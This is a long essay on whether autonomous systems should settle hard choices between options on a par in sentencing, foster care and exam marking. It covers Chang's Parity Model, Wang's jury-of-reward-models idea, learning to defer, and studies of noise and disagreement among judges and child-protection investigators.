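Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when autonomous machines leave nobody responsible for an outcome. A caseworker who must separate two brothers whatever she does might be relieved to have a machine choose which of them moves. But their parents would have nobody to hold to account, and a public agency that breaks up a family owes them an explanation.

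### A commitment that binds someone else

In Chang's theory, a commitment creates reasons for the person who makes it. The student who commits to intellectual excitement has to live the philosopher's life herself. But when a judge commits to public protection, the burglar goes to prison, though he made no such commitment. If he asks why protecting the public should count for more than his new job, the judge can only cite her own commitment.

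Chang allows that people can commit on behalf of an organisation. In *how to think rationally*, she describes a hiring committee choosing between two candidates who are on a par: Adam, who is loyal and popular but slow, and Biff, who is very productive but not much of a team player. The committee could decide that the firm cares most about team spirit and hire Adam. Biff never agreed to that priority, but few people would say the firm had wronged him.

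A judge might commit on behalf of the state in the same way, with authority that comes from her office. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this kind of power to a chairperson's power to run a meeting, which nobody else in the room has. But if the judge's office is what entitles her to choose between the two sentences, her private act of will adds little to the justification she can offer the burglar. A judge who holds the same office and drifts would have the same legal authority. Premise 4 then seems to be partly about who may legitimately settle such conflicts for other people, and less about what happens in a judge's mind.

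A court system also has many judges, whereas the firm has one committee. One judge may put public protection first while another puts rehabilitation first, and either may change her mind the next week. Goodman regards inconsistency in a person's choices as a mark of agency, not irrationality. That view is harder to accept in sentencing than in personal choices such as holidays. Two burglars with the same record who receive different sentences are unlikely to find it reassuring, and the state would struggle to tell both of them that it stands behind the value the judge put first in their case.

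### Settling the conflict in advance

A legislature could avoid this by committing once to a rule that a machine then applies to everyone. Wang describes a working model of this approach in Bertsimas and colleagues' research on liver transplants. When a donor dies, doctors need to know how far the liver should travel. Sharing organs over a wide area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys raise costs and the risk of damage to the organ.

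One policy the researchers studied ranks patients waiting for a liver by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 32 and is 500 miles away, and another has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If the penalty is 0.005 points per mile, the first patient scores 29.5 and the second 27.75, so the liver goes to the sicker patient. If the penalty is 0.01, they score 27 and 27.5, and the liver goes to the closer patient. Once somebody has set the penalty, a computer can rank every patient without having to resolve any hard cases.

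The researchers used historical US records to simulate hundreds of organ allocation policies. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They could then discard any policy that another policy beat on some measures without doing worse on the rest. Among the remaining policies, doing better on one measure meant doing worse on another, and the researchers left the choice to policy makers.

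This example is a serious problem for the argument. Human beings commit in it, so premise 4 can be true even though a machine decides every individual case. To conclude that a machine must not settle hard cases, the argument needs the further premise that people must make the commitment afresh in each case.

Goodman seems to reject that premise. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. He lists several definitions of fairness, such as giving both sexes equal chances of success or giving similar people similar results, and explains that satisfying one usually means violating another. He regards the choice between them as a hard case that only people can settle. But he says that once people have committed to a definition, engineers can build it into an AI system. It is unclear why such a commitment could govern thousands of job applications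 but not thousands of burglary sentences.

Laitinen and Sahlgren give three reasons for doubting that a commitment programmed in advance can settle hard cases adequately. The first is that the machine would no longer treat the choice as hard. If its settings always rank prison above a community order for a third burglary, it applies that ranking, and the people who rely on it may forget that anyone ever found the choice hard.

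Their second reason is that a rule creates new hard cases. The legislature might prefer prison to an ordinary community order, but a judge might then have the option of a community order with a place in a residential drug clinic. Prison and this improved order may again be on a par, and the legislature never compared them. Lawmakers can add a clause about clinics, but the next case may involve a sick parent or a newborn child.

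The third objection is that engineers who program a priority exercise power but may have no right to make that commitment for other people. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to someone who builds a faulty voting machine, which pre-empts the voters' decision without being a vote. This is a good objection to a software company that sets sentencing weights by itself, but a much weaker one to an elected legislature, which already sets minimum sentences.

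A law also differs from a commitment in Chang's sense because it binds people until someone repeals it. A commitment can still influence later decisions, and Chang says that the hiring committee's choice of team spirit affects whom the firm hires afterwards. But the committee could decide differently about the next pair of candidates, while a machine applying a statute would have to follow it every time. The fixed rule may help the burglar, since he can look it up before he is sentenced and his lawyer can argue that the court has misapplied it.

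How well a rule works depends on what its makers can foresee and compare. Liver allocation policies have effects that researchers can count, such as deaths and miles travelled, so policy makers can see roughly what they would give up. Marking schemes are also rules of this kind, and examiners already accept them. A legislature could estimate how a sentencing rule would affect reoffending and the number of people in prison, though no simulation would show whether offenders got what they deserved. Foster care is the least promising domain for rules. Even a reasonable-sounding rule, such as putting relatives first, could place a child with an uncle the child fears if he is the only willing relative, and no list of exceptions is likely to cover every family.

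### Whether density matters

Premises 2 to 4 are about single cases. If they are true and no rule has settled the matter, a machine should not decide the burglar's case, even if it is the only hard one that year. Even a domain made up entirely of hard cases gives no special reason to keep machines out if the premises are false. The density of hard cases affects how much work remains for the machine, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone can identify the hard cases beforehand.

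Suppose a court has 1,000 burglary cases and someone can reliably identify the hard ones. If 10% are hard, people decide 100 cases and the machine may decide the other 900. If 60% are hard, people decide 600. The machine is less useful when more cases are hard, but there is no more reason to forbid it from deciding the easy ones.

If nobody can identify the hard cases, the court has to give the machine either all 1,000 or none. Goodman thinks there is no obvious way to tell in advance when a hard case will arise, so this possibility is a real one. Let $h$ be the density of hard cases, $b$ the benefit when the machine decides an easy case, and $c$ the harm when it settles a hard one. Letting it decide everything does more good than harm only if

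$$(1-h)\,b > h\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If a machine does four times as much harm by settling a hard case as it does good by deciding an easy one, density must be below 20% for autonomy to do more good than harm. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but the formula shows why opponents of autonomy care about density. It also shows that density alone cannot decide the matter, because a court that saw little harm in a machine settling hard cases could accept a great many of them. Someone who thinks every such decision wrongs the person concerned would reject this calculation and so would not need premise 1.

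Chang has another reason to think the number of hard cases matters. When her Cherwell interviewer suggested that AI might go wrong only in hard cases, she replied that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on the distortion at scale amounts to misalignment. Her example, in *how to think rationally*, is an algorithm that ranks John above Mary for a job when the two are on a par. Mary takes a worse-paid job and moves to a poorer area, and other algorithms then count her pay and address against her when she applies for a car loan. Each later decision makes the original, false ranking look more accurate.

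The same thing could happen to the burglar. If a machine ranks prison above a community order when they are on a par, he may lose his job and have a prison sentence on his record, and a later risk score may count both against him. A judge who chose prison would start the same sequence, but she hears only some of the cases, and her colleagues may choose differently. A machine used across a whole state would favour the same value every time. If a machine always placed children with relatives when an aunt and a nearby foster family were on a par, no single placement would be a mistake, but all those children would have to leave their schools and friends.

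## Whether a machine can recognise a hard case and hand it back

A court that wants machines to decide only the easy cases needs a way to identify the hard ones. In Chang's proposed redesign, the machine would recognise a hard case, stop, and refer it to a person. Most existing software could not do this because of how it compares options.

### Weighted sums

Suppose an agency scores the girl's two possible homes from 0 to 10 for family ties and for schooling. Her aunt's home, A, scores 9 for family ties and 4 for schooling, while the foster family's home, B, scores 4 and 9. A simple program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and recommends the home with the higher total. If family ties have weight $w$ and schooling has the rest, the totals are

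$$S_A = 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w, \qquad S_B = 4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w.$$

Home A wins if the weight $w$ is above 0.5, home B wins if it is below, and they tie at exactly 0.5. At 0.51, for example, A wins by 6.55 to 6.45. Someone has to choose the weight, and whatever they choose, the program outputs either a ranking or a tie and has no way to mark the case as hard.

Suppose the agency's caseworkers can defend any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and nothing they know about the girl narrows the range. B scores higher at one end and A at the other. The aunt then finds a tutor, which raises A's schooling score from 4 to 4.5 and gives an improved option, A+.

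| Weight on family ties | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 7.00 |
| 0.45 | 6.25 | 6.53 | 6.75 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 6.50 |
| 0.55 | 6.75 | 6.98 | 6.25 |
| 0.60 | 7.00 | 7.20 | 6.00 |

A+ beats A at every weight, but B still beats A+ at 0.40 and 0.45, so the tutor does not settle the choice. The aunt's schooling score would have to rise above about 5.7 for her home to beat B at every weight in the range. A program with its weight fixed at 0.5 would score A and B equally and recommend the aunt as soon as she found the tutor.

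A program that referred a case to a person whenever the totals were close would miss some hard cases and refer some easy ones. At a weight of 0.6, A beats B by a full point even though the choice is hard, so the program would decide it alone. If one foster family scored 6 and 6 and another scored 6.1 and 6, the program would refer the choice because their totals are almost identical, even though the second family is better at every weight in the range.

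Nor does it help to learn the weights from past decisions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of human choice that AI researchers most often use for this. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the better one. With two homes, this gives

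$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}.$$

If caseworkers chose the relative in half of all cases like the girl's, and their choices were not purely random, the formula would fit only if $U_A = U_B$. The system would rate the homes as equally good, even if every caseworker had found the choice hard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other representations, including partial orders, which can leave a pair of options unranked, and utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. They think learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Marking to a published scheme is arguably such a task, unlike choosing a child's home.

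### Pareto fronts

Some programs don't use weights. They discard an option if another is better on at least one count and no worse on the others. The remaining options form the Pareto front. If a third home scored 8 for family ties and 3 for schooling, the program would discard it because the aunt's home scores higher on both, leaving the aunt's home and the foster family's.

Wang explains that the options left on a Pareto front do not always present a hard choice. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front, because each is better in some respect, but nobody would find that choice hard. A home that scores 9 for family ties and 8.9 for schooling is clearly better than one that scores 2 and 9, but it does not remove the second home from the front, because the second scores slightly higher for schooling.

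The front can also contain exact ties. Someone who cared equally about a point of family ties and a point of schooling would find A and B equally good, and both would still be on the front. So a Pareto front can rule out bad placements, but it doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones or from exact ties.

### The Parity Model

According to Cheng's account of Chang's talk, a machine that compares A with B can currently give three answers: A, B, or that they are equal. Chang's Parity Model adds a fourth, that the case is hard. The Oxford Faculty of Law explains that the system would then prompt people, such as a hiring committee, to say which values matter most in the situation. Their answer would change both the outcome and the algorithm, which would affect how the machine ranks later options.

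The table of weights shows how this might work, though the real model may use different mathematics. The machine flags the girl's case because the higher-scoring home changes as the weight on family ties rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Her caseworkers commit to family ties, and the machine makes the smallest change that ranks the aunt's home first, dropping every weight up to 0.5. A month later it has to place a boy. His uncle's home scores 8 for family ties and 5 for schooling, and a nearby foster home scores 5 and 7.8. His case would have been hard on the original range, because the uncle's home wins only at weights above about 0.48. Now it wins at every remaining weight, so the machine places the boy there without asking anyone.

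This makes the model more like a fixed rule than it first appears. The boy's caseworkers never committed to family ties, and if his case had come first, they might have committed to schooling and changed the girl's outcome. The effect is less worrying in a firm, where one committee may hire for every post, than in an agency where different people are responsible for different families.

The model also has to detect whether the caseworker made a commitment. A caseworker might have chosen the aunt simply because the paperwork was already half finished. If the model treated that choice as a commitment to family ties, it would decide the boy's case, and every later child's, by a priority that nobody held.

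The Oxford Faculty of Law describes the project as a one-year effort with simplified "toy" models, supported by a UK Systemic AI Safety grant. The team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. One strand focuses on recruitment, and in another the team is building a prototype app that uses a language model to help people with hard choices in their own lives and draw out possible commitments. The description gives no test results, and none had turned up elsewhere by October 2026. Chang told Cherwell that redesigning AI in this way would be expensive but is necessary for alignment.

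### Wang's two problems

Wang calls the difficulty of noticing a hard choice the Identification Problem and the difficulty of settling one the Resolution Problem. He thinks current AI agents have both. They cannot identify hard choices, he argues, because they are built to find the optimal option, and a hard choice has none. In his view, training a language model on several written principles does not solve this, because the trade-offs between the principles happen during training and still go into a single score.

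His possible solution resembles the table above. It draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each have a different but permissible ranking. Wang would give an AI agent several reward models with slightly different weights, each acting as a juror. If all the models rank the same option highest, the agent chooses it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice counts as hard.

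Engineers already combine models this way, but they usually take the majority's answer. In the table, A+ beats B at three of the five weights, so a majority vote would send the girl to her aunt. Wang requires unanimity, so the girl's case would still count as hard. He offers this as a concept he hasn't tested, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

An agency could use this idea without first deciding whether Chang is right about parity. Broome, for instance, could treat each juror as one acceptable way to make "better for her" precise. But someone has to choose the jurors. If the agency thought that only weights from 0.55 to 0.7 were defensible, the aunt's home would win at all of them and the same case would be easy. The system can only find cases that are hard according to the weights it has, and caseworkers may disagree about which weights to include and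 whether the aunt's home deserves a 9 for family ties.

Even if this works, the Resolution Problem remains, because picking at random does not resolve a choice in Wang's sense. Some experimental systems can already adjust their own reward models, but Wang points out that they do this by following higher-level rules that people designed, and for those people's purposes.

A system could adjust its objectives within limits. Wang thinks those limits might be hard to set, however, and he worries that people would find such a system's decisions even harder to explain. The burglar's lawyer, for example, would have to argue against priorities that might have changed the week before.

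Wang is more doubtful than Chang about referring hard choices to people. He thinks it would be a double standard to object to AI only because it can't recognise hard choices, since people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without requiring this of them. The inability matters more in AI, though, because developers often design it for more general tasks and people supervise it less directly. Handing choices back can also defeat a machine's purpose or make it dangerous, as it would if a self-driving car returned control to the driver at every hard choice.

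That objection is weaker here. Wang himself thinks the problem deserves most attention where agents do not have to choose very often or very fast, and a court can usually wait for a judge. An agency can usually wait for a caseworker too, except when it needs a bed for a child at eleven at night. An exam board's difficulty is volume, because if it hands back one in ten of a million answers, people still have to mark 100,000.

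Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a different way to decide when to ask people. They want AI systems to approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach under fair conditions. A system could follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation between the parties, or bring the actual people together. They think it should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the resources it uses, so it would bring people together only when the likely improvement justified the extra resources.

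In one version of their framework, Levine and colleagues measure the benefit by multiplying together each person's gain in utility. This assumes the system can put a number on what the girl gains from each home, which Wang thinks it may be unable to do in a hard case. Levine and colleagues say much of their framework could still work with another measure. Using simulations for foster care raises a further difficulty, because a mother whose agreement the system simulated has not actually agreed.

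### Uncertainty and value conflict

Engineers already know how to make a system hand back cases when it is uncertain. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold and refer every case below it. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed a more sophisticated method, learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). It also takes into account how well the person would do. Put simply, if $e_M$ is the machine's expected error rate on a case, $e_H$ the person's, and $k$ the cost of the person's time, the machine should hand the case back when

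$$e_H + k < e_M.$$

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending is wrong about 30% of burglars with long records, while judges are wrong about 35%. The tool should keep those cases. But the tool might be wrong about 40% of burglars with unusual histories, while judges, who can question them in court, are wrong about 25%. If the judge's time counts as 5 percentage points of error, the judge's total is 30%, which is still below the tool's 40%, so the tool should hand those cases back.

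This makes sense for predictions, because the burglar's later record shows whether the tool or the judge was right. But no later event shows that eighteen months in prison was the correct sentence, so neither of them has an error rate for the sentence itself. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They use "normative uncertainty" for features of the world that a system still has to learn before it can behave optimally, and "normative indeterminacy" for situations that lack a prior standard or consensus. More data can reduce normative uncertainty, but it cannot supply the missing standard.

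A case can therefore be hard even when its outcomes are easy to predict. A system might predict with near-complete confidence that the girl would stay close to her family at her aunt's and keep her friends at the foster home. It would then have no reason to defer, although choosing between the two homes is hard. A tool may also be unable to predict whether an elderly shoplifter with no record will steal again. It would hand her case back, even if the case is easy because a small fine is the best sentence either way.

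Entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options, has the same weakness. An even split between two homes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split has about 0.47. Wang objects that a system may split its probabilities evenly because it lacks information or because the options are equal, so high entropy doesn't show that a choice is hard. Entropy can also be low when the choice is hard. A system whose training examples almost always favoured relatives might still give the aunt 99%.

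### Language models and value conflicts

A large language model can describe a choice as hard. If a caseworker describes the two homes to a current chatbot, it will probably list what is good about each and add that there is no easy answer. Wang accepts this but thinks the model itself does not face a hard choice, because it is predicting text about a decision-maker and has no stake in the outcome. Still, an agency that only wants to know which files to send to a caseworker might be content with a model that labels hard cases accurately, whether or not it faces a hard choice itself.

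Such labels are useful only if they are stable, and there is evidence that language models' answers to dilemmas are not. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Unlike the people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a judge asked whether the burglar should go to prison, and "no" again when she asked whether he should stay out of prison. The researchers concluded that the bias probably came from fine-tuning the models to be chatbots.

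Models also disagree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced twelve leading models to trade one value off against another. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of the scenarios. An agency could use several models as a crude version of Wang's jury and refer a case to a person when they split. But models may disagree because their makers trained them differently, even if their views aren't all defensible, and they may agree on a hard case because they learned from much of the same text.

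Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may be steadier. The studies also don't show whether a model can tell a hard choice from a tie or from a lack of information, and Wang argues that no existing research does. Economic experiments on language models assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Tests built on conflicting principles pick out the same options as a Pareto front, which is the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another.

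A better test would be to ask a model to compare A with B several times, changing the order and wording, and then to replace A with A+, a slightly improved version. If the model consistently preferred A+ to A but called both A against B and A+ against B hard, its answers would at least fit the pattern of a hard choice. Wang would not accept this as proof, because he thinks behaviour alone cannot distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty. Researchers could reduce that problem by giving the model every relevant fact.

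*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives a more general reason for caution. Truths about the physical world have to be consistent with one another, so a model may be able to fill gaps in its training data by working out what fits. Values can conflict, so consistency is a weaker guide to what someone should do. The article concludes that the less a model can rely on consistency among truths, the less people can rely on the model to deliberate for them.

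### What a court would hand back

Suppose a hypothetical court has 1,000 burglary cases, 400 of them hard. Its system correctly flags 80% of the hard cases for people to decide and wrongly flags 10% of the easy ones. People therefore decide 380 cases, 320 hard and 60 easy. The system decides the other 620, which include 540 easy cases and 80 hard ones it failed to flag.

This is a large improvement on having no way to identify hard cases. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that the machine does one unit of good for each easy case it decides and four units of harm for each hard one. If it decided all 1,000 cases, it would do 600 units of good and 1,600 of harm. With the flags, it would do 540 units of good and 320 of harm, before counting the judges' time. It would still decide 80 hard cases, and someone who thinks this wrongs each person involved would still object.

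The court could make the system more cautious. If 400 of 1,000 cases were hard, and the system caught 95% of those but also flagged 30% of the easy ones, people would decide 560 cases and the system would miss 20 hard ones. The balance also depends on how many cases are hard. If only 100 of the 1,000 were hard, and the system caught 80% of those and flagged 10% of the easy ones, as it did originally, it would flag 80 hard cases and 90 easy ones. More than half of the cases it handed back would not have needed a person.

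These error rates are invented, and a real court would struggle to measure its own because it would have no list of the 400 hard cases. It could ask judges to examine a random tenth of the 620 unflagged cases. If the figures above were right, about eight of those 62 would be hard. But the judges might disagree about which cases were hard and which only had thin files.

The court could also learn from complaints. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to treat dissent from the people a system affects as evidence that its design may need to change. A burglar whose case the machine failed to recognise as hard has good reason to complain, but he can do so only if the court tells him that the machine alone decided his sentence.

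## How far human decision-makers disagree

When an AI system returns a hard case to humans, the case goes to whichever judge, caseworker or examiner is next on the rota, and a colleague might have decided it differently. Researchers have measured this variation by giving many people the same case and by comparing the decisions of people who receive similar cases.

### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "noise" for this variation in their book *Noise* (2021). They define it as unwanted variability in judgments, whereas bias is the average error. A court whose judges are too harsh on average is biased, and it is also noisy if their decisions vary widely around that average. Many courts are probably both biased and noisy.

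Suppose three judges each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster, with these results in months:

| | Burglar | Fraudster | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Judge B | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Judge C | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| Average | 24 | 24 | 24 |

If the right sentence for the burglar were 20 months, the judges' errors would be −2, 4 and 10. The average error, or bias, is 4. Noise is the standard deviation of the three sentences, about 4.9. Squaring each error and taking the average gives a mean squared error of 40, which splits exactly into two parts:

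$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2, \qquad 40 = 16 + 24.$$

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that this equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. Using it means assuming that there is a right sentence. If there isn't one, it is an open question whether the variation counts as error.

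Measuring noise does not require knowing the right sentence, however, because the sentences of 18, 24 and 30 months differ by the same amount whether the burglar deserved 20 months or 40. Kahneman and his co-authors therefore recommend a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives people in the same job the same realistic cases and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but an audit found a difference of about 55%.

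### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Judge C is harsher than judge A overall, with an average sentence of 36 months against 12, a difference known as level noise. The judges also disagree about which offender deserves the longer sentence. Judge A gives the fraudster a third of the burglar's sentence, while judge C gives the fraudster more than the burglar. This is pattern noise, the variation that remains after allowing for each judge's general harshness and each case's average sentence.

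System noise is the total variation between judges sentencing the same case. To calculate it, we take the variance of the burglar's three sentences (24) and of the fraudster's (216), and average them to get 120. The variance of the judges' own averages is 96, and the remaining 24 is pattern noise:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2, \qquad 120 = 96 + 24.$$

A judge may also decide the same case differently on a Monday and a Thursday, which is occasion noise. Kahneman and his co-authors treat it as part of pattern noise, so that

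$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2.$$

A researcher can measure the two parts directly only by giving the same judge the same case twice without her recognising it, and few studies do this.

Some psychologists dislike calling the stable part noise. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, call it a person's "judgment policy", which reflects her goals, values, training and experience. They think differences in policy often come from honest differences of opinion. Judge C may give the same heavy sentences for fraud whether she thinks it is a worse wrong than burglary, which is a value judgment, or thinks long sentences deter fraudsters better than burglars, which is a belief about facts.

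### Judges with identical cases

Kahneman and his co-authors explain their formulas using *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a study of federal judges across the United States. In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 judges and asked each to sentence sixteen hypothetical offenders. Each description gave seven facts, including whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, the offender's age and his record. The main analysis covers 3,328 sentences from 208 judges, with an average prison term of seven years.

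The published analysis gives the sum of squares, a measure of total variation, for each source of disagreement. It is 23,916 for differences between the judges' averages and 37,985 for their different responses to particular cases. Dividing each by 3,328 gives the squared noise, in years:

$$\text{level noise}^2 = \frac{23{,}916}{3{,}328} \approx 7.2, \qquad \text{pattern noise}^2 = \frac{37{,}985}{3{,}328} \approx 11.4.$$

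The variances of level noise and pattern noise add up to about 18.6, the variance of system noise. As standard deviations, level noise is 2.7 years, pattern noise 3.4 years and system noise 4.3 years. If the sentences for each case followed a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by nearly five years on average when sentencing the same offender.

The pattern noise figure includes occasion noise, because each judge saw each case only once. Some of the variation may also have arisen because judges were told only seven facts and may have imagined the defendants differently. Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement, and they treat their figures as indicators, not precise measures, of disparity in real courts.

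Still, much of the pattern noise was systematic. Judges' different reactions to the type of crime accounted for 11.7% of the total variation in prison terms, and their different reactions to the offender's record accounted for another 4.8%. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges disagreed about how serious white-collar crime is compared with common crime.

The study also provides some direct evidence that judges' values conflict. Each judge named the main goal of the sentence in four of the sixteen cases. One case involved a fraudster aged 18 to 24 who had four convictions and had taken less than $1,000. Of the 56 judges who named a goal for his sentence, 20% chose deterring others, 24% deterring him, 20% rehabilitation, 20% incapacitation (keeping him from offending by locking him up) and 16% retribution. In about half of the sixteen cases, judges who chose incapacitation gave the longest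 prison terms, and those who chose rehabilitation usually gave the shortest.

The judges named their goals after passing sentence, so some may have picked a goal to fit the sentence. The researchers also used a very lenient statistical test to count some of the differences as significant. But the answers are hard to explain if all the judges wanted the same thing and only predicted the results differently.

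Judges' factual beliefs mattered too. Among 116 judges who answered further questions, their views on how well the system achieved its goals, such as rehabilitating offenders, explained about 15% of the variation in their average prison terms. How important they considered deterrence and incapacitation explained about 8%. A judge can give long sentences because she cares most about public safety or because of what she believes prison does to people.

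An earlier experiment used much fuller files. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont up to thirty presentence reports, the background documents judges read before sentencing. Twenty were edited versions of real reports, chosen to represent the judges' ordinary work. In sixteen of these twenty cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the offender should be locked up.

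In the first case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. Of the 45 judges whose sentences could be ranked, twelve gave at least fifteen years and another twelve gave eight years or less, so the spread did not come from a couple of unusual judges. Parole would have narrowed the gap in time served, since the man would have been eligible after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

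Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently severe or lenient. Almost all were harsh in some cases and mild in others, so pattern noise mattered much more than level noise. The researchers could not find a pattern that explained these swings, and experience on the bench did not reduce them. The judges read the same reports, so differences in the files could not have caused the disagreement. But the study does not show whether the judges made different predictions or had different priorities.

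A judge in an experiment also knows that nobody will go to prison, and may not read carefully. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, avoided this problem by using a Polish exam on which judicial candidates' careers depended. All 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read the same court file of more than 100 pages, write a judgment and justify the sentence.

According to Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. This is strong evidence that careful reading does not make people agree. But the candidates were at the start of their careers, and a single exam cannot show which of them were generally harsh and which reacted unusually to this offender. Their written reasons might show which purposes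 they put first, although exam candidates have an incentive to write what they think the markers want.

### Judges in real courts

Many American courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over several hundred cases, judges in the same courthouse should therefore see similar mixes of offenders, so a large difference in their average sentences probably comes from the judges. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* found that in half of the federal courthouses it covered, the median prison sentence differed by 16 months or more between judges. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges with their city's average, updating a 2012 report that found that sentences increasingly depended on which judge heard the case.

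Comparing judges' average sentences uses real sentences, but it mainly picks up level noise, which is variation in how severe judges are overall. If one judge gives burglars three years and fraudsters one, and another does the reverse, their averages may be identical even though they disagree about every case. Differences between averages can therefore greatly understate how much a sentence depends on the judge.

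The best-known evidence of occasion noise comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Newspapers soon reported that judges were denying parole because they were hungry.

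Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the effect remained when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner (2016) offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and refusals about 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with mostly refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce at least part of the drop.

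The original figures are therefore poor evidence for an effect as large as the headlines suggested. In a better-controlled study, *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Nobody thinks a football result changes what a child deserves, so a difference like this reflects neither a factual disagreement nor a value conflict.

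### Investigators who remove more children

Foster care researchers also use chance assignment. Many agencies give each new report of abuse or neglect to the next investigator on a rota, so investigators in the same office receive a similar mix of families. Some investigators still remove more children than others. Economists have used these differences to study how removal affects children whom one investigator would remove and another would leave at home.

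Suppose two investigators each receive 1,000 similar children. The stricter one removes 50 and the more lenient one 30. Years later, the police have arrested 104 of the first group and 100 of the second. If the investigators affected arrests only through removal, the extra 4 arrests came from the extra 20 removals:

$$\text{effect of removal} = \frac{0.104 - 0.100}{0.050 - 0.030} = 0.2.$$

Removal would then have raised the chance of arrest by 20 percentage points for children whom one investigator would remove and the other would not. The figure does not apply to children whom both would remove or neither would.

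Joseph Doyle (2007) used this method in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, with records from Illinois. He found that children on the margin of removal, especially older ones, tended to have less delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings when they stayed at home. In *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (2008), he found that those placed in foster care had arrest, conviction and imprisonment rates two to three times as high as those who stayed at home. His estimates were imprecise, and he urged caution about their size.

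In Michigan, by contrast, Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) found in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* that removal made children safer and improved their schooling. Most of the gains came after the children had left foster care, usually to return to their parents, which suggests that the parents had used the time to improve. In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Anthony Bald and colleagues (2022) studied children in Rhode Island whom investigators had seen before the age of six. Removal raised girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a grade, but had no detectable effect on boys.

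These findings do not necessarily contradict one another, because they cover different states, periods and ages, and what happens to children after removal also differs. They mean that when investigators would disagree about removing a child, a strict investigator may harm such children in one place and help them in another. Higher test scores also do not show that removal was right, because none of these measures includes what a girl loses by spending a year away from her mother.

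Removal rates, like average sentences, mainly measure level noise. Two investigators who each remove 40 children in 1,000 might choose different children. This pattern noise also complicates the calculation above, which assumes that the stricter investigator would remove every child the more lenient one would. If one worries most about drugs and the other about violence, that assumption fails and the estimate is harder to interpret.

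The method can also detect bias. Baron, Doyle, Emanuel and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination in Multiphase Systems*, compared Michigan children who had the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were roughly one and a half times as likely to end in foster care as calls about white children. The system would have been biased even if every investigator had shown the same disparity and there had been no noise.

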